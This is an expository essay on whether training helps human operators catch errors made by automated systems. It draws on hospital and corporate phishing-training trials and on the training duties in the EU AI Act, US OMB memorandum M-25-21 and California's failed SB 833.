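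The proportion of errors in the practice cases probably matters too. In the second Qazi trial, half the recommendations were flawed. That is an efficient way to measure whether doctors catch errors, but people trained on such a mix might expect half of a system's answers to be wrong. The AutoCAMS trainees met two missed faults in ten, still far more than most working systems produce. If errors were as rare in training as in practice, a trainee might never see one. Trainers can instead tell trainees the real rate and include enough difficult correct outputs that trainees can't do well by rejecting anything suspicious.

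## How to measure a training mandate: the hospital phishing trial

The best test of employer-required training concerns deceptive email, not AI. In 2023 UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, sent its staff fake phishing emails and gave those who fell for them different lessons. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analyzed eight months of results from more than 19,500 employees in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. No study of AI operator training seems to have come close to that scale.

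A fake phishing email is a planted error, so an employer could use much the same design to test whether training helps operators catch a system's mistakes.

### Five groups and ten emails

The hospital trained its staff in two ways. Everyone had to take a yearly online security course with videos and quizzes. An employee who clicked the link in a fake email could also land on a web page with a short lesson.

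The hospital randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950 and kept them in the same group throughout the trial. Every employee received one fake phishing email a month, and the hospital split each group four ways so that people got the emails in different orders. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four groups, people who clicked got either written tips or an interactive exercise, and the lesson was either general or about the email they had just clicked.

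Every group had to receive the same emails because some were much more tempting than others. A request to reset an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8 percent of recipients, while a notice about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8 percent. A company that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June could report a 94 percent drop in its click rate even if its employees had learned nothing.

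Hospital policy required everyone to take the yearly course, so the researchers couldn't randomize it. Instead, they compared people by how long ago they had finished it. If the course taught something that people then forgot, those who had just taken it should have clicked on fewer phishing links.

### A small benefit from lessons and none visible from the course

Employees who had just taken the yearly course did no better than those who had taken it longer ago. For every 30 days since an employee had finished it, the odds of failing a test (the chance of failing divided by the chance of passing) changed by a factor of 0.998, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.996 to 1.000. That lowers the odds by about 2 percent over a year, whereas they would rise if the course had a benefit that faded.

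The hospital had no untrained group to compare with, so the flat result doesn't quite prove that the course was useless. A benefit that never faded would give the same result, and one that vanished within days might too. But a permanent benefit seems unlikely, given how quickly people lose other skills, and a benefit that lasts a few days does little good when people take the course once a year.

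The lessons after a click helped slightly. The failure rates below are simple averages of the rates Ho and colleagues report for each of the ten emails.

| What people saw after clicking | Average failure rate | Share of lessons finished |
|---|---|---|
| Error page (control) | 13.8% | No lesson |
| General written tips | 12.2% | 32.6% |
| General interactive exercise | 11.9% | 15.6% |
| Written tips about that email | 12.0% | 24.2% |
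| Interactive exercise about that email | 12.1% | 23.5% |

On average, the four training groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The difference was too consistent to be chance, but it was much smaller than the difference in failure rates between easy and hard emails. Over the eight months, 56 percent of all employees clicked at least once, including hundreds who avoided the first seven fake emails and clicked on the eighth.

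The 1.7-point difference is the effect of the whole policy, and it is smaller than the effect of a lesson on the people who got one. Employees saw a lesson only after they clicked, and about 90 percent hadn't clicked going into the second month. If a third of each group had seen a lesson by the time of a typical test, and only they benefited, their failure rate fell by about 5 points. Training everyone at the start would avoid this dilution, although the people who hadn't clicked may also have had less to learn.

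Most lessons went unfinished. In 37 to 51 percent of cases, depending on the format, people closed the page immediately, and more than three quarters of visits lasted under a minute. People finished 23 percent of the lessons they saw for the first time and 24 percent of the later ones, so boredom with repeated lessons doesn't explain the low completion rate.

All four formats did about equally well and few employees read any of them, so the benefit may have come mostly from employees learning that they had just been fooled. The control group saw an error page that didn't mention phishing. A later experiment, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), supports this explanation. According to Ho and colleagues, employees who received lessons did no better than those who received only an email warning of consequences if they failed again, which is much cheaper than a training program.

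### Why people who finish a lesson look better

One result looks much more encouraging. Among employees assigned to interactive lessons, those who finished at least one had 19 percent lower odds of failing later tests than those who received a lesson but never finished one.

Nobody assigned employees to finish the lessons, so those who did may have been more careful or less busy to begin with. Suppose careful employees fail 10 percent of tests and everyone else fails 12.5 percent, whatever lessons they see. If the careful employees finish and the others don't, the finishers will fail 20 percent less often, even though the lessons taught them nothing.

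Ho and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but offer some evidence against it. People who finished the written lessons did no better than those who didn't, so conscientiousness alone doesn't seem to explain the result. This is fair, but the two formats may select different people. Employees had to answer every question to finish an interactive lesson, but could finish a written one by clicking a button at the bottom of the page.

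Comparing the randomized groups can't settle whether finishing the interactive lessons helps. Employees assigned to interactive lessons failed 12.0 percent of the time and those assigned to written ones 12.1 percent, but so few people finished that even a real benefit would hardly have moved the average. The small overall gap is between randomly assigned groups, which makes it the more trustworthy number. UC San Diego's own summary, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, misdescribes it as a gap between employees who had completed the training and those who hadn't.

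Retraining after an error has the same problem in reverse, because it reaches the people who were most likely to err anyway. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) examined 17 phishing tests of 19,341 university employees, in which anyone who clicked saw a lesson. People who had clicked on one test clicked on the next 20.0 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent for people who hadn't. After adjusting for people's histories and for lasting differences between them, the researchers attributed between 1.4 and 7.1 points of this 10.7-point gap to the click and its lesson, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the raw rates that the lesson had doubled the risk.

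That is still an increase, and Hydari and colleagues suggest that clicking without any bad consequence may embolden people. Lesson pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the increase. The study's estimates are weaker evidence than a randomized comparison because they depend on a statistical model having captured everything relevant about each employee.

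An employer could also read the same data too favorably by looking only at the people who clicked and saw the lesson, 80 percent of whom didn't click next time. Among the people who got no lesson, 91 percent didn't click next time. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier hospital study that comes close to a retraining mandate. Employees who had failed at least five tests had to take an intensive course, and they continued to fail more often than their colleagues. Because they had been worse from the start, the hospital needed to compare them with similar employees who hadn't taken the course to tell whether it helped.

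### Studies that found larger effects

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reported that lessons shown to employees after they clicked on a simulated phishing email didn't make them more resistant to phishing, and may have made them less resistant. The study covered more than 14,000 employees of a large company over 15 months. They could skip the lesson, so an obvious response is to make it compulsory.

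*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed 20 European companies that required anyone who fell for a fake phishing email to complete a short lesson before going back to work. The failure rate among about 1,300 employees dropped from 8.5 percent in January 2024 to an average of 4.2 percent in the last three months of the year, a large and fairly lasting improvement.

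The compulsory lessons may well have helped, but the companies had no untrained group for comparison, and the emails changed over the year. One email fooled 36 percent of its recipients, and two fooled nobody. The lowest failure rate, 2.8 percent, came in August, when many employees were on vacation and not reading their email.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70 percent of employees who failed once never failed again, and mistakenly treat this as a 70 percent reduction in risk. Employees failed 5.1 percent of tests overall and received at most ten. If everyone were equally likely to click, someone who failed halfway through and had about five tests left would have a 77 percent chance of passing all five without any lesson (0.949⁵).

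The largest dataset has a similar weakness. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* covers more than 2.9 million fake emails and reports that employees' odds of clicking fell as campaigns were repeated. Practice could explain the drop, but so could easier emails or the departure of careless staff.

### Attendance, knowledge, behavior and harm

Some of the disagreement about whether training works comes from measuring different things. An employer can look for an effect at four levels.

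| Level | Example from phishing | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | 83.7% of hospital staff were up to date with the yearly course | Whether they learned anything |
| Knowledge | New hires at the European companies had to get 8 of 10 quiz questions right | Whether they use it at work |
| Behavior | Clicks on fake emails | Whether a real click would have done damage |
| Harm | Break-ins that began with an employee's click | Whether a change is more than luck, because break-ins are rare |

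Training tends to look more effective when studies measure knowledge than when they measure behavior. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) pooled 69 studies of cybersecurity training. The training improved knowledge, attitudes and similar measures by 1.02 standard deviations, which is a large effect. The estimated improvement in behavior was 0.36 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect could be substantial or zero.

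Most retraining orders, including Detroit's, measure only attendance. Harm matters most, but an employer would wait years for enough of it to measure. Behavior on planted errors is usually the best compromise, though an imperfect one. In phishing tests at the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, 12.5 percent of people clicked, but only 3.0 percent went on to enter a password in the tests that asked for one.

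### Randomizing the start date

An employer under a retraining order may feel it can't leave anyone untrained, but it usually can't train everyone on the same day. It can use the waiting time as an experiment, called a staggered rollout.

Suppose an employer has 260 operators. It draws lots, trains half of them in January and the other half in July, and plants errors in everyone's work during the spring. It then compares the trained half with the half still waiting, over the same weeks. If the vendor updates the software in April, both halves use the new version, so the update can't be mistaken for an effect of training.

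If four groups start in January, April, July and October, the employer can also measure how much the course's effect fades. In November, it can compare the January group, which took the course ten months earlier, with the October group, which took it one month earlier. Ho and colleagues made the same comparison for the yearly course, but here the employer assigns the dates at random.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, ran a similar trial at an American financial technology company. About 12,000 employees received one fake email each after compulsory training, while 462 others received theirs before training. In the trained group, 10.5 percent clicked, compared with 9.8 percent in the untrained group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

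The company had to train most of its staff for compliance, so it kept the untrained group small. Because the groups were so unequal, the data from 12,511 people are only about as precise as a comparison between two groups of 890. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from trained employees doing about 2 points better than untrained ones to doing 3.5 points worse. The hospital's 1.7-point benefit falls within that range, so the paper's title overstates what its data show.

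A small control group can also produce an early positive result that later disappears. Rozema and Davis (2025) wrote in a poster on the project, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, that interactive training raised reporting of suspicious emails by 37 percent. In the full paper, 9.9 percent of the interactive training group reported the email, compared with 8.9 percent of the untrained group, and the difference wasn't significant.

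When training is staggered, people waiting for the course may make mistakes it would have prevented, so staggering isn't suitable for a system too dangerous for untrained people to use. Trained operators may also pass on what they learned to colleagues who are still waiting, which makes the course look less effective than it is. The employer can reduce this effect by randomly assigning whole teams rather than individuals, but the trial will then need more people.

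### What the test has to include

Trained and untrained operators should get planted errors of equal difficulty, and the simplest way to ensure this is to give both groups the same errors. The errors should resemble the system's real mistakes, including kinds that the course didn't cover. Someone must also remove each error before it does damage, so that a false face match planted in a detective's caseload, for example, never leads to an arrest.

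The employer should test operators again, without warning, three or six months after the course, because a test the same afternoon measures only what people remember a few hours later. The hospital did this well with its monthly emails.

The hospital trial did less well at detecting excessive caution. It counted only clicks on fake emails, so an employee who stopped opening email would have had a perfect score. Ho and colleagues mention that training might lead people to report more harmless emails, which would take up the security staff's time, but they didn't measure whether it did. A test for operators should include correct outputs and count how many the operators reject.

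### How many operators a test needs

Employers who do test their training are likely to test it on too few people. Suppose operators miss 20 percent of planted errors, and the employer hopes that a course will reduce this to 15 percent. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (the test's *power*) and a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference when there is none. The usual approximation for the number of judgements in each group is:

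*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk, and 0.84 to the 80 percent power. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 900 judgements per group.

Twenty judgements by one operator give the employer less information than 20 judgements by 20 operators, because a careless operator tends to be careless every time. If each operator judges 20 planted errors and those judgements are independent, the employer needs 45 operators per group, or 900 judgements. If the correlation between one operator's judgements is 0.1, the employer has to multiply that total by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9. It then needs about 2,600 judgements, or 130 operators, per group.

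Testing each operator more doesn't greatly reduce the number of operators needed. With 100 planted errors each, the employer would still need about 98 operators per group, and no amount of testing would bring that number below 90. Uber's Tempe center, with 254 safety drivers, would have been almost exactly large enough for a trial with 20 planted errors per driver, presumably in a simulator. A police unit with 30 detectives would have to pool its results with other departments.

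The numbers rise steeply for smaller effects and rarer events:

| Change to detect | Judgements or operations per group |
|---|---|
| Missed planted errors fall from 20% to 15% | About 900 |
| Failures fall from 13.8% to 12.1%, as in the hospital | About 6,100 |
| Accidents fall from 1 in 10,000 operations to 1 in 20,000 | About 470,000 |

These figures treat every judgement or operation as independent, so real tests would need more of them. The hospital had planned to detect a gap of 5 points, but it could detect a much smaller one because it had thousands of people in each group and tested them every month.

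The last row shows why accident counts are a poor way to judge a course. Even if a course halved the accident rate, about 70 accidents would have to happen before the employer could detect the improvement.

### From hospital staff to operators

Avoiding phishing distracts nurses from looking after patients, and Ho and colleagues think this is probably why so few people read the lessons. Checking is most or all of the job for an operator who reviews a system's output all day, so she has more reason to pay attention to a course and more chances to use what it teaches. But she also has more time to grow complacent, and unlike the hospital's staff, she may never hear about the errors she missed.

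An employer also has more control over operators, because it can refuse them access until they pass a test. The European companies required new hires to pass the ten-question quiz this way. During hiring periods, newcomers were less than 10 percent of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the phishing failures, so they failed at least three times as often as everyone else, even though they had all passed the quiz. The quiz may have kept out people who would have done even worse, but passing it clearly didn't show that someone could spot a fake email on a busy morning.

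Requiring people to finish a course isn't enough to make it work either. The hospital's yearly course was compulsory, and Ho and colleagues cite *Content, Nudges and Incentives* as evidence that compulsion doesn't make the lessons people get after clicking a phishing link more effective. The results from the 20 European companies suggest the opposite, but they can't outweigh this evidence because there was no control group.

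None of these phishing studies tested several hours of practice with a system that fails, the kind of training that helped the students in the spacecraft simulations. An employer that gives its operators a brief online lesson therefore has little reason to expect better results than the hospital's. Requiring operators to catch planted errors before they can use the system would be something the hospital didn't try, and the employer could test whether the practice helps by randomly choosing who gets it first.

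## Training duties in European and American AI rules

Companies in the European Union that use AI have had a general duty to train their staff since February 2025, whether or not their systems have harmed anyone. US federal agencies had until April 2026 to train the people who run their riskiest systems. Neither rule requires employers to test staff with planted errors or to compare trained staff with untrained staff, so an employer can comply without learning whether its training works.

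### AI literacy under Article 4

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, divides most duties between *providers*, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and *deployers*, which use one in their work. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is a deployer. Article 4 applies to both groups and covers every kind of AI, including a chatbot that drafts emails.

Article 4 of the *EU AI Act* originally required companies to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operates AI for them. On July 27, 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy." Companies don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual," but they must still consider what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom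 it will affect.

The words "to their best extent" had already made this a duty of effort, so a company wasn't automatically in breach if one clerk failed to learn. An authority could previously ask whether the staff's knowledge was sufficient, but now it can ask little more than whether the company took supportive measures. An online lesson might be enough, even if most people close it within a minute, as the hospital's employees did.

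According to the regulation's preamble, a strict duty didn't suit every type of company and especially burdened smaller ones, though the preamble gives no figures. The regulation also shifts some of the work to governments. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must recommend common objectives. Good examples could help small companies more than a vague legal standard did.

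### Article 26 and the people who oversee high-risk systems

Article 26 covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Deployers must assign oversight of these systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support those people. The 2026 amendment left this duty unchanged.

Providers have a matching duty under Article 14, which Langer, Lazar and Baum reproduce in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). They must supply a system that enables overseers to:

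- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override that output
- stop the system safely

The two articles depend on each other. A deployer's staff can't interpret a confidence score that the provider has hidden, and a stop button is of little use if the deployer assigns oversight to someone who needs permission to press it.

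The second item requires only awareness of automation bias, and people can be aware of the bias and still show it, as the students in Skitka's research did.

Article 14 also has a rule for systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each confirm a match before a deployer acts on it. This resembles the second examiner in the Detroit settlement. But the rule doesn't apply to law enforcement or border control where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so it may not cover police work, where false matches have led to wrongful arrests.

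None of these duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

If a system was already in use before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless. A police force that installed face search software in 2025 might therefore have until 2030 to assign trained overseers, and a private company that keeps an old hiring tool might never have to. Vendors update most software, so whether the rules reach an older system will often depend on which updates count as significant. The amendment also requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, and those guidelines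 could define adequate training before the duty takes effect.

### What the Act requires after an incident

The Act doesn't expressly require anyone to retrain staff after an incident. Its main provisions on incidents and corrective action, which the amendment didn't rewrite, deal mostly with the system.

| Provision | Who must act | When | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20 | Provider | It has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act's rules | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system |
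| Article 26 | Deployer | It has reason to think the system presents a risk, or it identifies a serious incident | Report it, and suspend use if the system presents a risk |
| Article 73 | Provider | A serious incident occurs | Report it, usually within 15 days, investigate it and take corrective action |
| Article 79 | National authority | A system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules | Order corrective action, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days at most |

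A *serious incident* can be a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a wrongful arrest after a false match could qualify. Once a national authority receives a report under Article 73, it has seven days to take appropriate measures under the EU's general rules on unsafe products, which provide for recalls, withdrawals and bans. These measures would suit a fault like the one in the 737 MAX better than a detective's misreading of a match.

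An authority could probably order training in some cases. Article 79 of the EU AI Act refers to "all appropriate corrective actions," and the authority can direct deployers as well as providers. If it found that a hospital had assigned untrained people to oversee a diagnostic tool, it could tell the hospital to train or replace them. The hospital might object that the article is about bringing "the AI system" into compliance, and that its system already complies. Nobody can test this reading against Article 26 until the high-risk rules apply.

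Article 99 of the EU AI Act lets member states enforce the Act with "warnings and non-monetary measures" as well as fines, so national law could expressly allow an authority to order a training course.

The amendment created another possible route through the European Commission's AI Office, which now has sole authority over many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can order a company to take the measures needed to comply. It can also make a company's own promises binding, with daily penalties for breaking them of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover.

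A company could promise to retrain the staff who oversee its system, and the resulting order would look much like a retraining mandate. The office must publish the main content of such decisions. But its authority covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group, so it couldn't use these powers on a hospital that had bought its chatbot from an unrelated company.

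An incident could also lead to training without an order from a regulator. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep reviewing risks, including those they discover after the system is in use. They must first try to remove or reduce a risk through design, then control what remains, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. This sequence resembles the hierarchy of controls in workplace safety, and it makes training a supplement to design changes.

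### What US agencies must do

The American duty is narrower and has a clearer penalty. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. The memorandum requires training for operators of *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety.

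Agencies must give these operators "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" so that they can interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be specific to the system and to how the agency uses it, which is more demanding than a general course on AI. This approach is consistent with the experiments in which people learned to catch only the kind of failure they had practiced on. But each agency decides how often to repeat the training, and the memorandum sets no pass mark for the assessment.

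Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to adopt this and the other minimum practices, which include testing before deployment, an impact assessment and continued monitoring. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. There is no fine, but losing the system could matter more to an agency than a fine would. The memorandum governs only the agencies, so it gives a member of the public harmed by an untrained operator's mistake no right to enforce the rule.

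An agency can avoid the training requirement in three ways. It can run a pilot program of limited size and length, although it must still follow the minimum practices where practicable. Its chief AI officer can waive the requirement after finding in writing that compliance would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. Or the agency can decide that a use isn't high-impact after all.

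The last of these could matter a lot for face searches. The memorandum presumes that AI used to identify criminal suspects is high-impact, so it would seem to cover the FBI's former practice of letting largely untrained staff run face searches. But an agency could argue that a match is only a lead and so isn't a principal basis for an arrest, even though detectives in the wrongful arrest cases treated matches as a principal basis. An official who made that determination would have to document it, and the agency would normally have to publish a summary.

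The memorandum doesn't expressly require retraining after an incident either, although monitoring must lead to appropriate mitigations, which could include a training course. Its definition of a "significant modification" includes a change that makes earlier training misleading to users. After such a change, the agency must reassess the system's impact. The memorandum would be stronger if it also required the agency to retrain operators before they use the new version.

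### What agencies have disclosed

The public can learn very little about the quality of operator training from the agencies' reports. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gives agencies one multiple-choice question, for each high-impact system in full use, on whether they have established sufficient and periodic training. The form has no field for what the course covers, how often people take it or how many pass. Even an attendance record would reveal more, because an agency can establish a course that few people take.

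FedScoop, a news outlet that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies after the April deadline what they had done to comply. The Labor Department, NASA, the Department of Veterans Affairs, the State Department and two others had met the requirements. Other agencies had reclassified some of their uses or still had steps to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. The answers cover all the minimum practices together, so they don't show which agencies had fallen behind on training.

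Reclassifying a use may correct an earlier mistake, or it may be the easiest way to avoid the requirements. An outsider would need to read the agency's reasons to tell which. Agencies vary in how carefully they decide, and FedScoop's earlier review of their compliance plans found that some followed more complex steps than others.

Agencies also had to publish a summary of each waiver by April 3, 2026. Even for uses they keep secret, they must publish how many have waivers and how many requirements they waived for each. The National Law Review reports that the National Archives lets its chief AI officer grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances." Each waiver applies to particular requirements, so the summaries should show whether agencies are waiving operator training or another requirement, such as an appeals process.

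### California's failed bill

California considered a bill to require yearly training for people who oversee AI in critical infrastructure, such as dams, power and water systems (CalMatters, *SB 833*, 2025). The bill applied to state agencies that use AI to run infrastructure or control access to it. Someone at the agency would have had to monitor the system in real time and approve each action it proposed. If this would have substantially disrupted the system, the agency could have reviewed the system's actions periodically instead.

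Each agency would have had to put at least one employee in charge of this oversight. That person would have taken a yearly course in AI safety and risk management developed by the state's Department of Technology. A fixed interval is easier to enforce than the federal rule, which leaves the timing to each agency. But a single course for everyone could not easily have covered the particular ways a dam's control system fails, and the bill would have let an agency train just one person. The overseers would also have assessed their own agency's compliance each year, which isn't a demanding check.

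An earlier version came closer to linking training with incidents. It would have required state agencies and other organizations to report harmful AI failures, within four hours if the public faced an urgent threat. Each report would have described whether human oversight had helped to detect or prevent the failure, and any changes to that oversight. Over time, these reports could have shown what courses needed to cover. Lawmakers removed the reporting requirement in July 2025, so the yearly course has no evidence from incidents to guide it.

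The state Senate passed the bill 37–0 and an Assembly committee approved it 15–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025). The Assembly's Appropriations Committee then held it on August 13, 2026, which effectively killed it because the two-year session closed at the end of that month. The bill's deadline for agencies to set up their oversight had passed six weeks earlier.

CalMatters gives no reason for the committee's decision. Cost is a plausible one, since the California Legislature estimated that some of the costs could reach millions of dollars, depending on staffing. Most of that was probably for staff to monitor systems rather than for a yearly course.

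### Whether proof of training proves anything

Critics of training duties object that an authority can easily check whether someone took a course but not whether they can oversee the system. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, calls evidence of course attendance a "poor proxy" for the ability that Article 14 is meant to secure. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm, so he has a commercial interest in how companies prove that ability.

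His main example is a study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is good evidence that qualified people can fail at oversight, but a share of errors doesn't show how often the AI misled the clinicians or whether training would have helped.

Training records are useful for checking whether operators took a course, but much less useful for distinguishing a good course from a bad one. They would have revealed at once how few of the FBI's face search users had taken the recommended course.

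Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test compliance. An auditor can work through a checklist, or researchers can observe overseers at work and count the errors they catch. The table applies both methods to three parts of Article 14. The checklist questions are based on the paper's examples, and the observational tests are illustrative.

| What overseers must be able to do | Checklist question | Possible test |
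|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | Have they had adequate training? | Ask them to sort cases into those the system handles well and those it doesn't |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Has someone told them about it? | Count how many planted errors they accept |
| Stop the system | Is there a stop button? | Time how long they take to press it in a drill |

An employer could answer yes to all three questions even if its staff would fail all three tests. But running the tests requires people who know how to do experiments, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. The employer would also have to decide whether to repeat the tests after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running a test when the checklist result is unclear. A serious incident would also be a good reason to run one, because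 it suggests a problem that wasn't found with the checklist.

Bauer looks to contracts instead. A company that sells AI-assisted work with human backup could promise to pay its client if the work fails. The promise has to be larger than the loss if the client can't always prove the failure:

smallest adequate payment = client's loss ÷ chance of proving the failure

If a failure costs $100,000 and the client can prove it half the time, the company has to promise $200,000. This would give the company a strong reason to find out whether its overseers can catch errors, because a certificate wouldn't reduce what it owed.

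The company must have the money, though, and a court must be willing to enforce a payment of twice the actual loss. Bauer's model implies that courts in the United States and Austria would limit the payment to actual compensation. He knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human backup as a reason to enforce a larger payment. The idea also wouldn't help someone like Robert Williams, who had no contract with the company whose software helped put him in jail.

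### The case for a flexible duty

Supporters of the softer Article 4 have a good argument that the companies it covers need different kinds of training. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements doesn't need the same course as a bank that uses AI to assess loans. Langer and colleagues note that needs differ even among serious uses. Someone supervising a self-driving car must stay alert for long periods, while someone overseeing a hiring tool may need training in ethical reasoning. Requiring the same number of hours for everyone would waste some people's time and leave others unprepared.

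The other reason for flexibility is to help small companies, but they don't clearly benefit from vague rules. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, companies can't be sure they comply, and that this is hardest on small businesses with no compliance department. Some may avoid AI altogether. Yet almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can justify it afterward as the best available. The new Article 4 reduces the uncertainty by requiring less, but Article 26 still requires "necessary" training without defining the term.

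The law could let companies choose their training and still require evidence that it works. A small company can't run a trial like the hospital's, but it could estimate how well its staff catch errors. Suppose five employees each judge 20 planted errors and together miss 20 of the 100. If the judgements are independent, the true miss rate is probably between 13 and 29 percent. That range is too wide to show whether a course has lowered the rate by a few points, but it is enough to show that the employees miss far more than one error in 20.

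The provider could prepare the test. Article 14 already allows providers to identify oversight measures for deployers to carry out, and a set of planted errors could be one of them. A provider with 200 small customers would write the cases once, update them with each new version of the software, and combine the customers' results to see which errors people miss most. An outside auditor should choose some of the cases, because a provider has an interest in picking errors that are easy to catch.

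Such a test works best where people agree on the right answer. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so an auditor couldn't easily plant an "unfair" ranking of job applicants and expect every overseer to object. For a narrower test, the auditor could submit the same application twice under different names, alter one of the scores, and see whether the overseer notices the gap.
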